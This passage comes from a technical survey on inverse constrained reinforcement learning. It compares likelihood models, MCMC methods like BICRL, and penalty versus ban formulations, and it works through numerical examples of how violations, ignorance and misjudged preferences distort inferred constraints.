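*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to continuous states and actions. The method learns a cost for each state-action pair, instead of choosing constraints from a list, and subtracts that cost from the reward in the formula for Q. It alternates between training a simulated agent to do well under the current costs and raising the cost of whatever the agent does more than the demonstrators do. A neural network can represent both the agent's policy and the features on which the costs depend.

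In a later version, Baert and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the environment sometimes ignored the agent's action and moved it to a random neighbouring cell. As these random moves became more frequent, the agent earned slightly less reward and broke the true constraints slightly more often. Two methods based on ordinary trajectory entropy did well with little randomness but failed as it increased.

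Causal entropy may not account for the whole improvement, because the methods differ in other ways as well. Baert and colleagues' method also did better in three of five simulated robot tasks with deterministic outcomes, where the two kinds of entropy lead to the same model. Its results were also sensitive to the weight it gave to entropy, a setting that works like 1/β. In a swimming task, violations occurred in 33% of time steps at the lowest weight, 0.2% at ten times that weight, and 12% at a hundred times that weight.

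The method returns one cost function and no posterior. Liu and colleagues describe a modification to similar likelihoods that could cause problems in Bayesian inference. When a task can go on indefinitely, the product of action probabilities tends to zero under any policy, so some researchers raise the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an action at t = 20 counts for only 12% as much as one at the start. Passing up x at that point would multiply the odds of a ban by 1.16 instead of 3.39. This may be harmless when training a network, but it is a strange way to weigh evidence, because a choice doesn't become less informative by coming late in a trip.

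### Boltzmann choice among optimal values

Most Bayesian work on rewards uses an older model of single actions, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s, b))

where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting perfectly from then on. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the observed state-action pairs. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses exactly this product to learn rewards. In constraint inference, the observer computes Q\* with the actions in C removed or penalised.

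The model is slightly inconsistent about the demonstrator, who may make a mistake at any step but values each action as though they will make no mistakes afterward. Soft values avoid this problem by accounting for the randomness of later choices. This difference can greatly change the strength of the evidence.

In either model, each factor in the product depends only on a state and the action taken there. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists as an advantage of the Bayesian approach to rewards that it can use partial demonstrations and unconnected state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues claim the same advantage for their method of inferring constraints. If a camera at the start of the three-route task records someone turning towards y, that one frame multiplies the odds of a ban on x by 3.39. The full trip would multiply them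 by the same amount, because the demonstrator has no real choice along the rest of the y route.

With soft values and a time limit, the observer also needs to know how many steps the demonstrator has left, because Q depends on it. A discounted task with no time limit removes this requirement.

When the observer sees only a fragment of a demonstration, the product takes the demonstrator's first observed state as given and includes only the probabilities of the actions that follow. Suppose a camera halfway along the y route records a person walking forward, which they would do whether or not x was forbidden. Their presence there suggests that they passed up x, but the likelihood leaves this evidence out. To use it, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the person could have got there.

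*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the assumption behind the product, that the actions are independent given the Q-values. This implies that a demonstrator who has just passed up one way into x is no less likely to take the next one, unlike someone who has already decided to avoid x.

### Why each candidate means solving the task again

Under the trajectory formula, the rewards of the demonstrations cancel and only Z(C) remains. This does not happen with optimal values, because a ban on x lowers the value of every earlier action that would have led to x, including actions the demonstrator took for other reasons. The observer therefore has to recompute the optimal values for each candidate C.

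There are too many sets to try them all, so Bayesian methods commonly use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the candidates. A simple version for constraints repeats these steps:

1. Pick a cell at random and propose to change whether it is forbidden.
2. Solve the task under the proposed set and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
3. Multiply by the prior and divide by the same product for the current set. If the ratio is above one, move to the proposed set. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.

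Over a long run, the proportion of steps the walk spends at each set approaches that set's posterior probability. The observer never has to add up the likelihoods of all the sets, because the total cancels in the ratio. After five trips through y, for example, a walk at {x} accepts a proposed move to no constraint about once in 450 tries.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) identifies the repeated solving as the obstacle to using this approach on large problems. On the nine-by-nine grid, each solution takes about 13,000 small calculations, so 10,000 proposals take about 130 million, which a computer can do easily. If each solution required training a neural network for an hour, 10,000 proposals would take more than a year.

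Papadimitriou and Brown also criticise most earlier constraint inference methods for having to optimise a new policy at every iteration. Their ranking-based likelihood needs only the reward and penalties along each demonstration, which the observer can add up without solving the task.

### BICRL

BICRL, the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, applies this kind of sampling to constraints. It infers a set of forbidden states and the size of the penalty for entering one, and it outputs sampled pairs of the two. The observer can take the most probable pair or average the samples. Averaging the sets gives the marginal probability that each state is forbidden.

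Accounts of its likelihood need some care. Liu and colleagues write it with soft values and add this term to the reward:

λ log 1[the action is permitted]

The logarithm of one is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the printed formula gives a forbidden action an infinite penalty for any positive λ. Changing λ has no effect, and the demonstrations can't provide any evidence about it. But the survey also calls λ a penalty reward and says BICRL estimates it from the demonstrations, which makes sense only if the penalty is finite. The original method therefore very likely subtracts a fixed amount for each forbidden state. It probably also uses optimal values instead of soft ones, like the Bayesian methods for rewards that it extends.

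A finite penalty makes violations possible and slightly weakens the evidence from compliance. With a penalty of 3, the x route is worth −5. A demonstrator who knows about the penalty still takes that route occasionally, so a trip through y multiplies the odds of the ban by 3.03 instead of 3.39.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods, and that planning with those constraints led to safer policies. The method also works with random outcomes and suboptimal demonstrators. For larger problems, they propose a hierarchical version that infers the constraints in separate parts of the environment and then combines them. This leaves far fewer possibilities to consider, since a nine-by-nine grid has 2⁸¹ possible constraint sets, but each of its nine three-by-three blocks has only 512. The combined result probably loses some of the dependence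 between blocks. If a blocked route runs through two of them, it may be clear that one contains a forbidden cell but not which one.

Liu and colleagues consider extending BICRL to continuous states an open problem. They describe an alternative that trains a neural network to output a probability distribution over how permissible each state-action pair is. The method fits these distributions to the demonstrations and keeps them close to a prior, one pair at a time. It scales much better than MCMC, but treating its distributions as independent would be a mistake, for the same reason as it was for the row of cells on one route.

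### Counting routes and counting decisions

So far the trajectory formula and the Boltzmann model on optimal values have agreed about the three-route task, but they can disagree sharply if there is more than one way to take the x route. Suppose the x route has ten variants, each worth −2. The trajectory formula treats each as a separate option, so an unconstrained demonstrator becomes more likely to go through x. The observer's conclusion from one trip through y then depends on where the ten variants split, as the table shows for β = 1.

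| How the x route is laid out | Trajectory formula | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|
| One variant | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Ten variants that share their first move | 25 | 3.39 |
| Ten variants, each with its own first move | 25 | 25 |
| Ten doors into x, one after another along the y route | 25 | 1,760 |

Each number is the factor by which the trip multiplies the odds of {x} against no constraint. With equal priors on the four constraint sets, the probability that x is forbidden after one trip is 0.96 for a factor of 25 and 0.78 for a factor of 3.39. The causal-entropy model agrees with the trajectory formula here because every move succeeds. The model's soft value for the first move towards x includes a bonus of log 10 for the ten ways of continuing.

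With optimal values, a state's value is that of the best route out of it, so nine more routes of the same value don't change the value of the state reached by a shared first move. If each route has its own first move, the model counts ten separate actions.

At each of the first nine doors, a demonstrator who plans to use x can enter or wait for the next door, and both options are worth −2. The model therefore gives them an even chance of walking past each of these doors, and a 27% chance of walking past the last. Passing all ten by chance is extremely unlikely, so the model treats the trip as overwhelming evidence of a ban. A real person would probably decide once whether to use x and not reconsider at every door.

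The strength of the evidence can therefore depend on how finely the observer divides the floor, even though the person and the building haven't changed. If smaller cells turn the ten doors into twenty, the trajectory formula gives a factor of about 49 and the optimal-value model a factor of about 1.8 million.

Near-duplicate paths are common on grids. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the straight walk from the start to the goal takes eight moves. A walker could instead move up one row with a diagonal step and come back down with another, and there are 28 ways to do this in eight moves. Each is 0.83 longer than the straight walk, so at β = 1 it is 0.44 times as probable. Together, though, the 28 detours are about 12 times as probable as the straight walk, and most people crossing an empty room would not take detours that often.

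*LESS is More*, a 2020 paper by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, including Scobee and Sastry, addresses this problem for trajectories. The paper traces it to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which adding an option never changes the relative probabilities of the others. In a standard counterexample, commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the axiom implies that only a third of commuters will drive. In reality, the two buses would presumably share the existing passengers.

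Bobu and colleagues therefore reduce each trajectory's weight according to how many similar trajectories there are. If the ten variants of the x route count as identical, each gets a tenth of its old weight. Their total weight is then the same as for a single route, and the factor for a trip through y returns to 3.39.

The observer has to decide what makes two trajectories similar, and this choice needs care when inferring constraints. Two paths across a lawn may differ only in that one passes through a forbidden flower bed. If the model treats them as near-duplicates, they share the weight of about one path, and a ban on the flower bed shifts most of that weight to the permitted one. Someone who walks beside the bed then provides less evidence of a ban than the total for all other routes would suggest. That seems right if the walker doesn't care which of the two paths they take, but it makes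 a small forbidden area next to an equally good path hard to detect.

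## Demonstrations that break the constraint

The hard likelihood gives probability zero to any trip that touches C, so a single violation eliminates the true constraint set. Suppose a demonstrator who is not allowed to use x makes nineteen trips through y and then one through x. After the nineteen trips, the observer is over 99.9% sure that x is forbidden. The trip through x then multiplies the likelihoods of {x} and {x, z} by zero, and they stay at zero no matter how many more trips through y the observer sees.

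After the one trip through x, only no constraint and {z} remain, with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67 at β = 1. Both explain the trips poorly, because someone free to use x would take it on 14 or 15 of the twenty trips. If the observer also fits β, the best-fitting value is close to zero, since a person who nearly always takes y when x is open seems almost indifferent to reward. But someone indifferent to reward would also have gone through z several times if it were open. {z} therefore fits over 1,000 times as well as no constraint, and the observer concludes that z is forbidden.

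More data makes inference more likely to rule out the true constraint. If each demonstration has a 1% chance of containing a violation, the true constraint remains possible after a hundred demonstrations only 37% of the time.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledged that their algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. Otherwise, it may return a less restrictive set of constraints. They hoped that later methods could learn constraints that people generally respect, without needing to pick out the compliant demonstrations first. Picking them out is easy if a violation has a visible result, such as a collision, but otherwise the observer would need to know the constraint already.

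### Replacing the ban with a penalty

One repair is to let the demonstrator enter x at a cost. Under a penalty w, the x route is worth −2 − w. Suppose k of n trips go through x. The likelihood ratio between the penalty and no constraint is then

P(D | w) / P(D | ∅) = e^(−βwk) / (1 − p(1 − e^(−βw)))ⁿ

where p is again the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator goes through x, here 0.705. The numerator is the cost of the k violations. The denominator is the proportion of Z(∅) that remains after the penalty shrinks the term for x. If w grows without limit and k is zero, the formula reduces to the ratio for a hard constraint.

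With a penalty of 4 and β = 1, each trip that avoids x multiplies the odds of the penalty over no constraint by 3.25, and each trip through x divides them by about 17. Nineteen trips that avoid x and one that goes through it favour the penalty by about 3 × 10⁸ to one. The table shows how this figure depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty for x | Predicted share of trips through x | Likelihood ratio, 20 trips through y | Likelihood ratio, 19 through y and 1 through x |
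|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 24% | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 4% | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁶ |
| 25 | almost none | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| ban | none | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 0 |

If the demonstrator always complies, the data put only a lower limit on the penalty. Penalties of 10 and 25 and an outright ban all fit equally well, so the choice among them depends on the prior. One violation adds an upper limit. The best-fitting penalty is then 3.8, at which the model predicts that 5% of trips go through x, as observed.

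The last column also shows that a very large penalty chosen in advance is not a safe substitute for a ban. With a penalty of 25, a single violation makes the constraint less likely than no constraint. It is better to infer the penalty along with the constraint, as BICRL does. Papadimitriou and Brown infer both from rankings of demonstrations. Their MCMC algorithm proposes changes to the size of a feature's penalty and to whether its constraint is on, then returns the most probable values of both.

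A constraint that is on with a penalty of zero makes the same predictions as one that is off. The probability that a constraint is on therefore depends on the prior over its penalty. An observer who considers tiny penalties plausible will find it hard to rule out any constraint.

### Small penalties and large β

The penalty that fits the same twenty trips depends on β. For the model to predict one trip in twenty through x, the penalty must be 6.3 at β = 0.5, 3.8 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 2 and 1.6 at β = 5. As β grows further, the penalty approaches 1, the amount by which x is better than y.

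The demonstrator could therefore be a careless person facing a severe penalty or a careful one for whom x is slightly worse than y. The trips that avoided x help distinguish the two, because none of them went through z. If z carries no penalty, the data are about 380 times as likely with a careful demonstrator (β = 5) as with a careless one (β = 0.5). If z is forbidden too, the data are equally likely with either.

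The careful person may be following a rule, or may simply dislike x a bit more than the observer assumed. Their choices can't distinguish the two, because a penalty of 1.6 on x gives exactly the same likelihood as a reward of −3.6 for x and no rule. A ban makes a route impossible, which no finite reward can do, but a finite penalty only adjusts the reward, so it is less clear that it should be called a constraint. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, x is still the best route and the demonstrator takes it on 59% of trips, which few people would describe as obeying a rule.

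To report which cells are forbidden, an observer who allows finite penalties therefore has to choose the smallest penalty that counts as a prohibition. The observer can build this threshold into the prior or apply it after inference, but the demonstrations do not determine it.

### Replacing the ban with a learned probability

The other repair comes from deep learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the indicator with a neural network φ(s, a), which estimates how acceptable an action is. Its output always lies strictly between zero and one. Multiplying φ along the trajectory gives the likelihood

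P(D | φ) = ∏ᵢ exp(βR(ξᵢ)) φ(ξᵢ) / Z(φ)ⁿ, where φ(ξ) = ∏ₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

Z(φ) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) φ(ξ) over all trajectories. If φ could be exactly zero or one, the likelihood would be the hard likelihood. The method is meant for hard constraints, but because φ never reaches zero, a demonstration that violates the true constraint no longer rules it out.

As in Kim and colleagues' method, the observer alternates between training a simulated agent and updating the constraint. Each update raises φ on the steps that the demonstrators took and lowers it on the steps that the agent took. The changes cancel on steps that both take equally often. An extra term in the objective pushes φ towards one, so that the method forbids as little as possible. This term is needed because the likelihood does not fix the overall level of φ. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, halving φ everywhere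 leaves the likelihood unchanged, since every φ(ξ) shrinks by the same factor.

Later Bayesian methods reuse the likelihood. VICRL, from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives each state-action pair a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion, over φ. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also uses beta distributions, but puts a cautious value of φ into the likelihood instead of an average one. At 90% confidence, this is the value that φ exceeds with probability 0.9. If nine comparisons with demonstrations count in favour of a trajectory and none count against it, the cautious value is 0.79. With 99 such comparisons, it rises to 0.98. A small data set therefore leads to a stricter constraint. However, the method treats every demonstration as compliant, so a violation would presumably count as evidence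 that the action is safe.

### What φ means

The two repairs give the same likelihood. A trajectory's weight is exp(βR) times φ, which equals exp(βR + log φ), so φ acts as a penalty of −log φ / β. In their survey, Liu and colleagues likewise write the cost of an action as −log φ. A penalty of 4 at β = 1 corresponds to φ = 0.018, and the best fit to the twenty trips is φ(x) = 0.022.

φ is the factor by which the constraint multiplies the odds of going through x. Without a constraint, those odds are 2.39 to 1. The demonstrator's odds are 1 to 19, and dividing them by the unconstrained odds gives φ = 0.022. This is neither the probability that x is allowed nor the rate of violations, which is 5%.

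φ is a real probability for one kind of demonstrator. This person picks a route as though nothing were forbidden, finds x open with probability φ, and picks again if it is closed. Repeating this until a route is open produces exactly the φ likelihood. But this assumes that x opens and closes at random from one trip to the next. If the observer is instead unsure whether a fixed rule forbids x, the answer is the same for all twenty trips, so the right calculation is Bayes' rule over constraint sets.

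*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers another interpretation of φ. For a car changing lanes, φ is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. This fraction is a sensible quantity, but the likelihood is inconsistent with reading φ this way. Suppose 5% of people think x is acceptable and go through it on 70.5% of trips, while everyone else avoids it. About 3.5% of all trips then go through x, but the φ likelihood with φ(x) = 0.05 predicts 10.7%.

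Multiplying along the trajectory can also understate how many people would accept the whole manoeuvre. If a driver tailgates for ten steps and 90% of people would accept each step, the product is 0.35. But if the same 10% object at every step, 90% would accept the whole manoeuvre. The paper notes that φ for a trajectory need not be a product. When it is, its value at each step depends on how finely the observer divides time. If crossing x takes ten steps instead of one, the same fit requires φ = 0.68 per step, which would suggest that each step is probably acceptable.

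The value of φ also depends on how the observer trains the simulated agent. φ is never exactly one, so an agent allowed no violations could not do anything. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives the agent a small budget for the average of 1 − φ(ξ). Suppose the budget is 0.01 and φ is one on the other two routes. Training stops changing φ(x) when the agent uses x on 5% of its trips, as the demonstrators did. Under this budget, that happens when 1 − φ(x) is 0.2, so φ(x) settles at 0.8, or somewhat higher because of the push towards one. The formula gives 0.022 for the same data.

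### What the demonstrator tolerates

A hard constraint assumes that the demonstrator tolerates no violations. Models that allow some violations differ in what they take to be tolerable.

Glazier and colleagues ask whether people should always follow traffic rules or may break the speed limit in an emergency. In their model, a person breaks a rule when the gain is large enough. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a method that subtracts a learned penalty from the known reward. The penalty is a sum of weights, with one weight for each of 81 cells, 8 directions of movement and 3 colours. Training raises the weight of any feature that appears more often in the model's simulated trips than in the demonstrations.

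To compare their penalties with hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues turn each one into a probability that the feature is forbidden:

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ) / σ))

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. The formula gives a convenient scale for comparing penalties, but its values are not posterior probabilities. It was meant to give small probabilities to penalties near zero, but it gives 0.27 to a penalty of exactly zero. It also has no term for the amount of data. Finding a few severe penalties elsewhere raises σ, which lowers the probability for x even if the evidence about x has not changed.

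*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes that the demonstrator keeps the expected total cost below a limit. If the limit is three units of energy, for example, trips must use at most three on average, so some may use five if others use less than three. A hard constraint would require every trip to use at most three.

This model can explain the twenty trips without any noise in the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator may go through x on at most 5% of trips, the best plan is to do so on exactly 5% and take y on the rest. Under a fixed penalty, a perfect optimiser would mix the two routes only if they were equally good after the penalty.

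The method learns the cost function but fixes the limit beforehand, because doubling both would leave the constraint unchanged. It then raises the cost of what a simulated agent does, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit. With the limit set to 1, the cost of entering x rises to 20, because 5% of the trips go through x and 5% of 20 is 1. If half the trips had gone through x, the cost would have stopped at 2. The method therefore treats the demonstrators' average behavior as acceptable. The paper presents this as a way to cope with occasional violations, and it does prevent one bad trip from erasing the constraint. But the observer cannot learn that the demonstrators broke the rule more often than they should have. The paper also lists a related limitation, which is that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, the method is likely to learn some other constraint under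 which they would be optimal.

### Tests with violating demonstrations

Glazier and colleagues tested their method on nine-by-nine grids, with 10% of moves replaced by random ones. Each new grid had six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells, the start and goal were at least eight moves apart, and every penalty was 50. In ten runs with up to 100 demonstrations each, the method almost never added a constraint that did not exist, and its simulated trips were similar to the demonstrated ones.

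This test provides little evidence about deliberate violations. A straight move costs 4, so entering a penalised cell on purpose is worthwhile only if it saves more than twelve such moves, which must be rare on such a small grid. Nearly all the violations were probably accidental. The researchers also counted only false positives. They argue, reasonably, that it would be misleading to count constraints missed in places that nobody has a reason to approach. But violations cause missed constraints under the hard likelihood, and a low false positive rate cannot show that a method avoids this error.

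*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test. It uses five simulated robots, each with a boundary it must not cross. For a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah, the forbidden region starts three units behind the origin, and running backwards is easier than running forwards, so the robot has a reason to enter. The researchers trained expert agents that knew the boundary, then added random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained a violation. They compared four methods:

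- **GACL** trains a classifier to tell the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and adds its log output to the agent's reward.
- **BC2L** trains a similar classifier but uses it as a constraint on the agent.
- **MECL** finds the single φ that best fits the maximum-entropy likelihood.
- **VICRL** estimates a distribution over φ with the same likelihood.

As the share of violating trajectories rose, the agents trained on the learned constraints broke the true constraint much more often and earned less reward before doing so. The performance of GACL and BC2L declined the most. MECL was the most robust of the four, but its performance also dropped sharply when 80% of the trajectories violated the constraint.

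MECL was the most robust method, but it was not the safest to begin with. Even with compliant demonstrations, the Half-Cheetah agent trained with MECL crossed the boundary in 40% of test runs, compared with 47% for BC2L and zero for both GACL and VICRL. MECL and VICRL also share a likelihood that gives violations nonzero probability, so this property alone does not explain why MECL held up better.

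Some of the decline results from fitting the likelihood, because the best-fitting φ makes simulated trips resemble the demonstrations, including their violations. In the three-route task, an agent that follows the fitted model goes through x on 5% of trips, and it would do so on 50% if the demonstrators had. An observer who wants an agent that complies better than the demonstrators has to add that requirement separately, for instance by treating every action with a low φ as banned.

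The percentages also count trajectories, not steps. A Half-Cheetah trajectory can last 1,000 steps, and one forbidden step makes it a violation, so a data set with 80% violating trajectories may still consist mostly of permitted behaviour. The violations came from random actions, so the experiment tests accidental violations. Deliberate ones, such as those of a driver who speeds only when late, would be concentrated where they gain the most.

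The researchers used demonstrations from trained agents even for the benchmark's driving task, which is built from recordings of German motorways. They could not use human violations because nobody knows which constraints the recorded drivers were following, and so there would be no way to check the inferred constraints.

### Bans and penalties in a new task

The choice between a ban and a penalty matters most when the reward changes, as in the example from Liu and colleagues, where the route through the constrained state is worth 10 and the other route is worth 9. Their argument holds for a penalty of any size. Demonstrations that always avoid the state show only that the penalty exceeds the one unit gained by entering. Call the penalty 1 + η. If the reward for the other route falls by 2η, entering the state gains 1 + 2η. This exceeds the penalty, so an agent that learned the penalty will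 enter the state, while an agent that learned a ban will still avoid it.

When the data contain violations, there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the observer fits each model to the twenty trips at β = 1, and roadworks then make the routes through y and z four units worse. Agents that follow the different models then use x as follows.

| What the observer learned | Trips through x before the roadworks | Trips through x after |
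|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 71% | 99% |
| Penalty of 3.8 for x | 5% | 74% |
| At most 5% of trips through x | 5% | 5% |
| Ban on x | 0% | 0% |

The penalty and the limit on average cost made the same predictions about x in the old task, so the twenty trips could not have shown which was right.

The survey describes the difference as one of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a method makes where the data don't settle the question. It does not claim that bans are always better. If x is a bridge that might collapse, the agent should stay off it however long the detour. But if x is a bus lane, a person driving to hospital may be right to use it, and an agent that had learned a ban would take the longer route.

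Violations can help show which model applies if the observer sees tasks in which breaking the rule gains the demonstrator different amounts. Under a penalty, violations become more common as the gain rises. Under a limit on average cost, they stay at the limit. If they are slips, their frequency should depend little on the gain. Records of the same people before and after the roadworks would distinguish a penalty from the other two models within a few trips.

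The observer could also learn a combined reward with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then extract the constraint from it. Liu and colleagues think this is worth exploring but doubt it would be easier. To separate the constraint from the combined reward, the observer needs to know the weight of cost relative to reward, and finding that weight amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

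Experiments on transfer have not yet tested the survey's argument directly. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes learning a boundary from a simulated four-legged robot, then applying it to the same robot with two legs disabled and to a simpler robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Agents that used the φ from the main method matched expert performance. A version that added log φ to the reward during learning did equally well on the original robot, but on the new ones its constraint was so broad that agents earned less than if they had ignored constraints. During transfer, all the agents used φ in the same way, as a constraint with a small budget, so the difference came from how well each method had learned φ rather than from applying it as a penalty.

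Glazier and colleagues reused their penalties on new grids with different starts, goals and constrained cells. Agents that began with the old penalties learned faster from 50 new demonstrations and earned more reward than agents that began without them. The constrained cells were different, so the benefit presumably came from the penalties on colours and directions. But the size of the penalties relative to the reward lost on each move stayed the same, so a ban on the same colours and directions would probably have transferred just as well.

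## When the demonstrator does not behave as modelled

A single violation of a hard constraint makes the observer forbid too little, but most other departures from the model make it forbid too much. The observer sees only that the demonstrator avoided a cell, and the likelihood allows only two explanations, a ban or chance. If the demonstrator avoided the cell for some other reason, the avoidance still counts as evidence for a ban.

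The size of the error depends on p, the probability that the modelled demonstrator would use a route if it were open, and r, the fraction of trips on which the real demonstrator uses it when it is open. Each trip that avoids the route multiplies the odds of a false ban by 1/(1 − p), and the first trip that uses it reduces them to zero. If r is 0.05 for the x route, the real demonstrator will avoid it 19 times on average before first using it. Those 19 trips multiply the odds of a false ban by 2.7 if p is also 0.05, but by about 12 billion if p is 0.705, as in the three-route task at β = 1.

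If r is above zero for every permitted route, enough data will correct the error. Suppose moves always succeed and the demonstrator never breaks a rule. They will eventually take every permitted trajectory, which rules out every constraint set that forbids any of them. A set that forbids too little has a larger Z(C) than the true set, so each trip makes it less probable relative to the true set. The posterior therefore converges on sets that permit exactly the right trajectories, whatever β and reward the observer assumed. But if r is zero, the observer only becomes more certain of the false ban, and if r is tiny, the correction may take an impractical number of demonstrations.

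### Routes the demonstrator does not know about

Suppose x is allowed, but the demonstrator has never noticed the passage that leads to it. After five trips through y, an observer who assumes β = 1 is 99.8% sure that x is forbidden. Since r is zero, more trips make the observer even more confident. They can't reveal the mistake, because a demonstrator who doesn't know about x behaves exactly like one who is forbidden to use it.

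In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when an observer is wrong about the options a person was choosing among. In their example, a shopper overlooks a cheap packet of peanuts and buys an expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

Researchers simulated a person crossing four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best route they knew, and a robot inferred how much they minded lava and time from a list of routes it assumed they knew. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost when this list was wrong. If the list contained every route the person knew plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23. If the person also knew routes that were missing from the list, the average loss was 2.06,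 although the median was zero because a few very large losses produced most of the average. In the worst cases, the person had picked the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that they wanted long routes through lava. When the person knew the best route and it was also on the robot's list, the average loss was close to zero.

A robot that didn't realise the person was unaware of the best route usually became less sure about the reward than it should have been. An observer inferring constraints becomes far too sure, because a ban removes an option from the person's list just as ignorance does, so one of the observer's hypotheses always fits an ignorant person perfectly. After watching someone who knows only the z route make five trips, the observer would be over 99.9% sure that both x and y are forbidden.

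For the same reason, constraint inference should not follow Freedman and colleagues' suggestion that a robot err on the side of assuming a long list of options. The robot could wrongly infer that a route on the list is forbidden when the person simply never considered it.

A better remedy is to add ignorance as a hypothesis. Suppose the prior probability of a ban on x is q, and the probability that a person doesn't know about x is u. However many trips this person makes without using x, the probability of a ban rises only as far as

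q / (q + (1 − q)u)

With both numbers at 0.1, the limit is 0.53. Other people's trips help more. If three people avoid x and their knowledge of it is independent, the limit rises to 0.99, but it stays at 0.53 if they all followed the same map that omitted x. The observer could also ask the people whether they knew about x.

### Dislike that looks like a ban

A wrong nominal reward has a similar effect. Suppose x is a steep staircase, and the person values it at −4 instead of the −2 that the observer assumes. With every route open, they take x on 24% of trips, so there is about a one-in-four chance that they avoid it on five trips in a row. The observer would then be over 99% sure of a ban. A few more trips usually correct this error. But if the person hates stairs and values x at −10, they use it about once in 1,250 trips, so in practice more data increases the observer's confidence without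 improving its accuracy.

The opposite mistake leads the observer to infer too few constraints. If z is off limits and the demonstrator very much wants to go there, the fact that they stay away is strong evidence of a ban. An observer who thinks the demonstrator finds z unattractive will treat their absence as weak evidence. More trips that avoid z will strengthen that evidence, but slowly.

Scobee's walkers may have had a habit of passing on the left, so they are probably a real case of preference mistaken for prohibition. Shah and colleagues warn of the same problem: if the threshold is too low, their algorithm treats tiles as walls when the experts merely disliked them. They address this by learning the rewards along with the constraints. On a five-by-five grid, their method had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method that takes a single reward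 as known. If both methods mark each cell as either forbidden or not, that is less than one wrong cell out of 25, compared with about six.

Most of this gain may come from learning a reward at all, rather than from separating people with different tastes. In 50 repetitions with mixed demonstrations, fitting one reward to everybody gave an error of 0.027, and fitting two gave 0.023. The spread between repetitions was much larger than this difference.

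These tests also don't show that the method can distinguish a ban from a dislike that everyone shares. In the experiment where it found the forbidden water tiles, both kinds of expert also disliked water. To separate the two explanations, the observer needs a task in which x is worth much more than before, because someone who merely dislikes the stairs will then climb them.

### One careless trip

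If the assumed β is too high, a careless choice looks like obedience to a rule. Suppose nothing is forbidden and a person with β = 0.5 goes through z, as they do on about 12% of trips. The observer can rule out a ban on z, which leaves four possible forbidden sets: none, {x}, {y} and {x, y}. An observer who assumes β = 1 is then 87% sure that y is forbidden, and one who assumes β = 5 is over 99.9% sure.

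The false ban seldom lasts, because a person this careless uses y on a third of their trips. Even a trip through x makes the ban on y less likely. That ban seemed likely only because it helped explain why the person had settled for z, and once they have shown that x is open, a ban on y explains almost nothing about that choice. At β = 5, one trip through x returns the probability that y is forbidden to about one half.

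### Risk and misjudged odds

In the causal-entropy model, people care only about the average outcome of an action. McPherson and colleagues list this assumption among the open questions about their method. They suggest that risk sensitivity or prospect theory might describe human experts better. In prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities.

On the icy floor, where a fall at x is worth −4, a cautious person who judges routes by their worst outcome values x at −4, as the person who disliked stairs did, instead of at the average of −2. The gap widens if falls are rarer and more serious. If one crossing in ten leads to a fall worth −20, the average is still −2 and the model still predicts that an unconstrained person takes x on about 70% of trips, but the cautious person almost never takes it.

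Misjudging the odds has the same effect. Suppose the crossing has a 1% chance of a loss of 200, which again averages −2. A demonstrator who treats this chance as 3% values the route at −6 and takes it on about 4% of trips. The observer will usually become nearly certain that x is banned long before the demonstrator first uses it.

A false ban on a dangerous place can be a nuisance later, even if it seems harmless. If somebody puts grit on the ice, the cautious person will start to use x again, but a robot that learned a ban will still avoid it.

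People who underestimate a risk can make the observer forbid too little. If a person makes a move they think has a 5% chance of slipping into a forbidden cell, but the real chance is 25%, McPherson and colleagues' algorithm infers that the person accepts risks of up to 25%. Further demonstrations can raise this limit but never lower it, so they cannot correct the mistake.

### Habits

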